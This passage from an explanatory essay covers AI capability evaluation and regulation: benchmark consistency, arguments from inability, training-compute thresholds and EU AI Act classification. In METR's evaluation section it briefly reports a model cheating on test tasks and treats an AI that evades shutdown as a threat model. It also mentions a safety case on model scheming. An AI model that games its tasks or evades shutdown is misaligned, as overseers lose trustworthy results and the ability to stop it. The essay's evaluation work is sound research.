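An unreliable model can also get a high score. OpenAI scores one set of hacking challenges by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would pass such a challenge 72% of the time. For another test, OpenAI reports the success rate on single attempts, partly because an attacker who fails repeatedly is easier to detect. The better measure depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker with a private copy of some software can try to break it many times unnoticed, but on a defended network the first mistake may end the attack.

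*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much scores drop when models must answer consistently. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, and on that measure the same five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on consistency.

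GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries and gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, the second figure would have been only about 70%, but most of its errors fell on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A tester therefore can't predict how a model will do on a long task from its single-try score without also knowing whether its errors are scattered or concentrated. With scattered errors, a model that got each step right 97% of the time would complete twenty steps in a row only 54% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

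Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so these results probably understate how reliable models are on easy tasks. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The researchers count refusals as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score on the consistency measure by more than four points. OpenAI does the opposite for biology. Both choices make sense, because a refusal fails someone who wants the mugs counted but does not show that the model would be unable to help with a weapon.

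### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose passing a test is a strictly necessary marker for some dangerous capability, so every model with the capability passes, and that a model has a 5% chance of having it before testing. If 20% of models without the capability also pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability to 21%. If 95% of them pass, the ratio is 1.05 and the probability rises only to 5.2%. A fail would still rule the capability out, but hardly any new model fails. OpenAI's virology test may be close to this point, since every model in its latest comparison beats the median expert.

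If a test were a strictly sufficient marker for a capability, every model that passed it would have the capability, even if every new model passed. Developers who dismiss a test as saturated are therefore assuming that models without the capability can pass it, and they should be able to explain why.

METR's main measure shows how quickly a test can stop being useful for ruling out capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger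 set as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours.

Testers can sometimes make a saturated benchmark useful again by scoring it more strictly. All 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested scored at least 98.5% when one success in 16 attempts was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every attempt had to succeed. The stricter score separates the models by how consistently they succeed. A model with a low score may still succeed often enough to be dangerous, so a low score can help rule out only threats that require consistency.

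### Arguments from inability

An argument from inability concludes that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm in question, even if someone removed all its safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) and Goemans and colleagues set out similar versions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Experts identify the ways in which someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm, paying particular attention to the easiest.
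2. They choose test tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to help with any of these.
3. The model fails the tasks, by a clear margin, after thorough elicitation.
4. The model will stay incapable as its users modify it or as it learns during deployment.

The second step claims that passing the tests is a necessary marker, and the third claims that the model really does fail them. Inflated scores barely weaken this argument, because the case for inability is stronger if a model fails even when it has seen some of the answers and faces no defenders. Understated scores are the main danger, so elicitation matters a great deal. A model that scores 45% against a threshold of 50% has not been shown to lack the capability, because a larger token budget can add 12 points and a different scaffold can add 28. These gains differ so much between benchmarks that no single margin would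 suit them all.

METR made an argument of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It considered two threats: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR extended past trends on pessimistic assumptions and projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes after six more months of development. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either threat.

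Most of the problems with the test were too small to close that margin. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million. The model did worse with OpenAI's own scaffold than with METR's. But METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify, including that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

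The link between the tasks and the threat is usually harder to defend than the score. METR based its link largely on its experience that AI agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. That was reasonable in 2025, but the pattern may not hold for later models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Outside researchers reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly pursue their own goals, and the main disputes were about construct validity and whether the results would carry over to real use. The reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

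Goemans and colleagues also note that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest having outsiders check the selection. They add that a government might fine-tune the model on better data than the evaluators have, such as a private collection of software flaws. Vanschoren warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) that low scores on general benchmarks are a particularly poor basis for claiming that a model lacks a capability, because a model with low general scores can still be dangerous in one area.

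Arguments from inability also work only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on them at first, then have to argue that safeguards would prevent harm once models crossed dangerous thresholds. But the argument can fail before anyone shows that a model is dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours is below METR's 20-hour mark, but the estimate's upper bound is 60 hours, so METR's 2025 reasoning would not have cleared the model. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule the capability out.

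## Training compute as a trigger

Several laws use training compute as a starting point because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. However, compute is less closely tied to any particular capability than a test result is.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A dense language model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on every token. For such a model the usual estimate is:

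training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure. This estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

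Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters in use. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 235 billion would give about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

If a developer does not publish these numbers, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its training hardware and duration. When the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. On models whose true compute it knew, these benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are not independent evidence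 of capability, because they are derived from the model's measured performance.

The uncertainty can be large enough to obscure whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 3.8 × 10²⁶ in its later table of capability scores. California's threshold lies between the two. OpenAI presumably knows the true figure, but an outsider checking its compliance would not. The later table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud companies could verify a customer's compute without seeing the model's design or data, which would help if regulators arranged it.

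Proposals and laws also differ on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They reasoned that scaling research concerned this phase and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, for most models, pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the later phase that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's choice looks better now because, from late 2024, developers learned to use far more compute in post-training. Neither approach settles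 whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training data, a question Epoch AI also raises.

### Why compute predicts capability

If a developer keeps the design and training method fixed, a model's loss falls smoothly as compute rises. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and they often take this form:

L = E + aC⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. Researchers fit the positive constants a and b to past training runs. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above E by the same fraction.

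Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 score 115, 125 and 129 on the index, and were trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁴, 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The 14-point gap between the smallest and largest Llama therefore equals about a year of progress at the frontier.

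Even within one family of models, a regulator cannot use the formula to predict at what scale a particular capability will appear. Heim and Koessler note that models have got worse at some tasks as they grew, and that a model's abilities can appear to jump while its loss falls gradually. The larger problem for a law is that the formula's constants hold only for a particular training method, and developers change their methods every few months, while a statute may last for years.

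### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute because of this correlation and several practical advantages. Compute is cheap to calculate and hard to manipulate, and it tracks the cost of training. They estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

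Training compute has been described as an "initial filter" that sets aside the large majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. In this approach, developers and regulators then examine the remaining models with capability tests and risk assessments. The safeguards that are ultimately necessary depend on those results rather than on compute.

The same year, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker published a much less favourable assessment, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to the limited role they give compute.

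That reply answers only part of her criticism. A filter that selects models for examination does not need to mitigate risk by itself, and the examination can correct its false positives. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined, so the filter still has to be close to a necessary marker.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually, but to stay close enough for compute to serve as a trigger for some time. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but thought it unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Models released since then make it possible to check these expectations.

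### Capable models below the threshold

The scores and compute estimates below come from Epoch AI, which describes the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Brackets show the uncertainty range for each score.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.7 (118.4–125.2) |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131.0 (127.8–135.0) |
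| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 (129.4–139.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 (137.6–144.4) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 (137.0–143.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |

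DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and have almost the same score, but Grok 3 used about 100 times as much training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly beats GPT-4.5 with about one thirty-ninth of the compute, which puts it just below even the EU's threshold.

Better methods and data explain some of these gaps. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, used about one twenty-third as much compute as a version of GPT-4 from eighteen months earlier, but clearly beats it. Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B have the same number of parameters and used almost the same compute, yet Gemma 3, which is nine months newer, scores 131 against Gemma 2's 122.

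Post-training explains more. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which added only about 6% to the compute but nearly 7 points to the score. The largest Llama 3.1 model used almost five times as much compute as the middle one but scored less than 4 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it warns that its data are limited. If the estimate is about right, one advance used up all of Heim and Koessler's tenfold margin within months of their paper.

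Run-time compute is even harder to include in a threshold, because it depends on how each user runs the model, which the developer may not know when the duty begins. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more computation on each question, which the training total does not include. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough of this extra computation might make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. A model as old as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more run-time compute, but the paper also shows results in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with larger token budgets suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task.

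Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's outputs, can also bring a capability below a compute threshold. DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on R1's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developers can use this method to get comparable capabilities with substantially less compute. A large training run may still have been necessary, but for the teacher instead of the student. A rule could count the teacher's compute too, but this would be hard to enforce if the student's developer had collected answers from a competitor's public service.

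Specialised models are a separate problem because they never needed much compute. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for particular biological tasks, such as predicting protein structure, generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Data quality also matters much more for them, and researchers know little about how they scale. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools.

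The table supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, the index measures general capability, and a dangerous skill might depend more or less on compute than general scores do. Second, compute clearly still matters, since developers combine better methods with larger runs. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that more compute has consistently led to better performance.

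Falling below a high compute threshold is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is not the most capable in the world. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks some fixed capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, because any fixed capability takes less compute to reach each year. Rules about catastrophic harm mostly concern fixed capabilities, so Hooker seems to have been right about the weakness that matters most.

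### Weak models above the threshold

Compute is not a sufficient marker either. A developer can use a great deal of compute on poor data or a flawed method and get a mediocre model. GPT-4.5 was a good model when it came out, but its size helped less than OpenAI had presumably hoped. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. On Epoch AI's later estimates, GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 by more than 12 points with about a sixth of the compute, and SB 53's threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

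Epoch AI attributes this mainly to timing. OpenAI had found that extra post-training gave better returns than extra pre-training, but scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for, given the competition. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. The reversal may therefore have been temporary, but a similar one could follow any major change in method.

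As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes closer to a sufficient marker of any given capability and further from a necessary one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a more capable model, so crossing that threshold is better evidence that a model has the capability. But more models trained with less compute also reach it, so staying below the threshold is weaker evidence that a model lacks it. This makes the threshold less suitable as a first filter, which needs to be a necessary marker more than a sufficient one.

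The number of models above each threshold is also growing quickly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expects about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts treat a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that counted versions separately would cover more models.

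Many of these models will be well behind the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B is far above the EU's threshold, but scores 32 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released less than two years later. Such models are false positives if the rule is meant to find the most advanced models, but if it is meant to find models with some fixed dangerous capability, being behind the frontier is only weak evidence of whether they are false positives.

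### What the rules make follow from compute

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had the simplest structure. A developer had to report to the government if it trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The report covered the developer's plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The order did not require companies to red-team their models or protect the weights, but Heim and Koessler think the duty to report put strong pressure on them to do both. No model had officially crossed the general threshold by July 2024, so it applied mainly to future models.

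SB 53 uses the same general figure but adds conditions. According to Orrick, a frontier model must also be designed for generality of output, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and have learned from a broad data set. A specialised biology model therefore falls outside the law whatever its compute. The duty to publish a safety framework also depends on the developer's revenue. The legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so it did not treat compute or company size as necessary for danger.

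New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that had both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. To address the distillation problem, it also covered models distilled from these if their own compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq describes. The final version follows California's definition of a covered model, which has no distillation provision. The amendments, in force from 1 January 2027, also adopt California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

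South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires certain developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. Under its implementing rules, these duties cover systems that meet three conditions: they were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose risks with broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Reaching the compute threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a system just below it is exempt even if it clearly meets the other two conditions.

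| Rule | Compute is necessary for | Compute is sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting on a model | Reporting on a model |
| SB 53 | All duties on frontier developers | Lighter transparency duties, if the model is general-purpose with broad training data; a safety framework also requires high revenue |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | All duties on frontier developers | Basic duties, if the model meets California's other conditions; the additional duties also require high revenue |
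| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The safety duties for advanced systems | Nothing alone |

All four rules make passing a compute threshold necessary for the duty to apply, but the evidence that it is necessary for a dangerous capability is poor. The extra conditions in the three later rules exclude some harmless models, but they cannot bring in a dangerous model trained with less compute. Only the revoked order tried to address that problem, by setting a lower threshold for biology.

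### Federal coverage without a published marker

Since revoking the 2023 order, the US government has moved away from public thresholds. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

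In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers or why. Officials with this much freedom can act on evidence that a compute threshold would miss, such as a worrying result from a model trained with little compute. But developers cannot easily plan for criteria they have not seen, and outsiders cannot count the false positives and false negatives, which Frederick Schauer's comparison of rules with case-by-case judgement depends on.

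Members of Congress have proposed more open arrangements, though none is yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A decision to block a model would thus depend on a finding about danger, and any marker for coverage would only bring the model before the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so its definition of "advanced" would need to be more accurate than one that leads only to a report. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find a dangerous model even if its compute was unremarkable, provided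 that the company was covered.

### Updating the threshold

The obvious fix is to update the compute threshold regularly. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update it as needed. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but leaves it to the legislature to adopt them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act gives New York's financial regulator broad rulemaking power, which may be a quicker way to adapt parts of the law.

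Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. More efficient methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which argues for a lower threshold. A higher one may make sense because cheaper chips bring smaller developers above the current threshold, and because better understanding may show that models just above it are harmless. Epoch AI says chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. If that continues and training costs fall in proportion, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $21 million in 2027.

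A regulator can keep a compute threshold close to necessary for a fixed capability, or keep the number of covered models small, but probably cannot do both for long. Suppose a regulator in 2023 had set the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cover every model as capable as GPT-4. As the table of models shows, it would have had to lower the threshold to below 10²⁴ FLOP to cover Phi-4 at the end of 2024. By spring 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and a threshold between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered many of them.

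### Thresholds relative to the largest model

Another proposal would define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, which limits how many models it covers. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 new models that year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

The largest known run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of one tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵, would include GPT-5 but still exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. If another developer then trained a model with five times Grok 4's compute, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ and would no longer include GPT-5, although GPT-5 itself had not changed. A regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

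A relative threshold is better suited to finding unfamiliar models than dangerous ones. That can be a sensible aim. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because they may have capabilities nobody has seen before. Letting older models drop out of coverage makes sense if society has since learned to withstand them, for example by fixing the software flaws they can find. Without such adaptation, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after larger models appear.

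*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests keeping the usual 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and adding a lower one to deal with capability gained at run time. The lower threshold would have to be below 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover DeepSeek-R1. It would also cover many older and weaker models unless the rule had another way to identify systems that make good use of run-time compute.

### Rules that attach to companies

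A company's total spending on compute is in some ways a steadier measure than the size of any one training run. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The compute used to train its main model fell over the same period, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so a trigger based on spending would have captured growth that one based on the final training run missed. Epoch AI also finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A threshold for individual models doesn't count those experiments.

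If the duty covered everything a large developer makes, it would apply even to a smaller model with unusual capabilities that took little compute to train. The developer would also have less reason to argue over whether the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a distilled model's teacher counts toward the total.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act base their triggers only partly on the company. They test a developer's revenue, but only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that kept every model below that figure would have no obligations under either law, however large its revenue. New York's original RAISE bill defined a large developer partly by its total spending on compute for frontier models, over $100 million according to Mondaq. Compute spending reflects a developer's technical effort more closely than revenue, which depends on sales and may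 come long after the developer has a capable model.

Company triggers miss dangerous models from small developers, and this gap may widen. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to usually be widely available and unrestricted within a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. Someone can fine-tune such a model without a large training run or a large company. No threshold for compute, revenue or spending would identify that person, so the best time to find the danger is before the original developer releases the weights. A company trigger helps to do this only if that developer is large enough to meet it.

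## How the EU AI Act classifies models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act also starts from training compute, but compute matters less than under SB 53 or South Korea's AI Basic Act. A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can classify a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office.

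The provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Under Article 51 and Article 52 of the Act, the procedure works roughly as follows:

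1. Is the model a general-purpose AI model? If not, it cannot be a model with systemic risk.
2. Does it have high-impact capabilities? If so, it is a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that it has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. If not, has the Commission designated it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent? If so, it is also a model with systemic risk.
4. Can the provider of a model caught at step 2 show that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk? If so, the classification falls away.

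Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore neither necessary for classification nor conclusive. A model trained with less compute can still be classified if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, and a provider that succeeds at step 4 avoids classification for a model above the threshold.

### What counts as general-purpose

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. This definition contains no numbers, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text.

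The Commission chose 10²³ floating-point operations as the approximate compute for training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, that means about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Many one-billion-parameter models are almost certainly trained on far less. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

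The guidelines allow for the test being wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech passes the test but is not general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

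### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so a provider may have to notify it before there is a model to test. A provider that expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP has to keep counting compute even after release, because the Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

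Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards a model's total training compute. Including synthetic data generation could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates is only 3% below the threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

The duty to notify has a gap. On its face, Article 52 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. But under the guidelines, only two events trigger notification until the Commission adopts new benchmarks or thresholds: crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Also under the guidelines, a model is classified from the moment it has such capabilities. A provider could therefore be subject to all the extra duties for a low-compute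 model without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, and would have little reason to find out whether those duties applied.

### What a provider can argue

Under Article 52, a provider that wants to avoid classification for a model that meets the requirement must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

Read literally, this wording has the provider accept that its model meets "that requirement", which is having high-impact capabilities, and argue only that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider would be claiming that one of the world's most advanced models is, for some special reason, not dangerous. The guidelines give the most weight to a different argument, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities in the first place. They rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the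 high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, under which a model without those capabilities presents no systemic risk.

For this argument, the Commission wants benchmark results or, if the model is still in training, forecasts based on scaling laws, for example. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, expected tools and anything else relevant to its capabilities. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so ambiguous results would presumably not suffice.

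The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This uses compute twice, first to create the presumption and then to judge the arguments against it. That makes sense before training, when little other evidence exists, but less sense once there are test scores, which measure capability more directly.

A provider can still argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of this argument succeeding, and they exclude its most obvious version, that the provider's safeguards already control the risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) read the Act differently in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They think high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and give the example of a model with near-perfect guardrails that does not truly exhibit systemic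 risk.

The Commission's position seems better on this point, because if good safeguards removed a model from the classification, they would also remove the legal duty to maintain them. It is less clear how the Commission would treat a developer that left dangerous biology out of the training data. This omission is a safeguard, but it is also a characteristic of the model that reduces what the model can do even if somebody steals it.

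The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if the model turns out to be much more capable than forecast. The Commission can still designate the model later.

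### Designation and the number of users

Step 3 lets the Commission correct false negatives, which a compute threshold alone cannot do. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
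- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights and no passing mark. None of them is necessary or sufficient for designation.

Reach is the criterion least like the others. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only that criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. The number of users affects how far any harm would spread, but it isn't evidence that a model can, for example, find unknown software flaws. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased outputs from a leading language model could distort decisions in hiring,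 lending and content moderation at the same time, because so many products depend on the model.

The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so these capabilities are necessary for such a risk, but they are not necessary for classification as a model with systemic risk. Article 51 also allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and Recital 111 offers reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. A mediocre model with millions of users could therefore be classified as a model with systemic risk, even though it should not present one under the Act's definition.

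Counting registered users also works poorly for open models. People can download and run these models without registering, so a provider might not know how many businesses use its model.

Once the Commission designates a model, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, so an argument that the Commission was wrong from the start does not seem to qualify.

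### When someone else modifies the model

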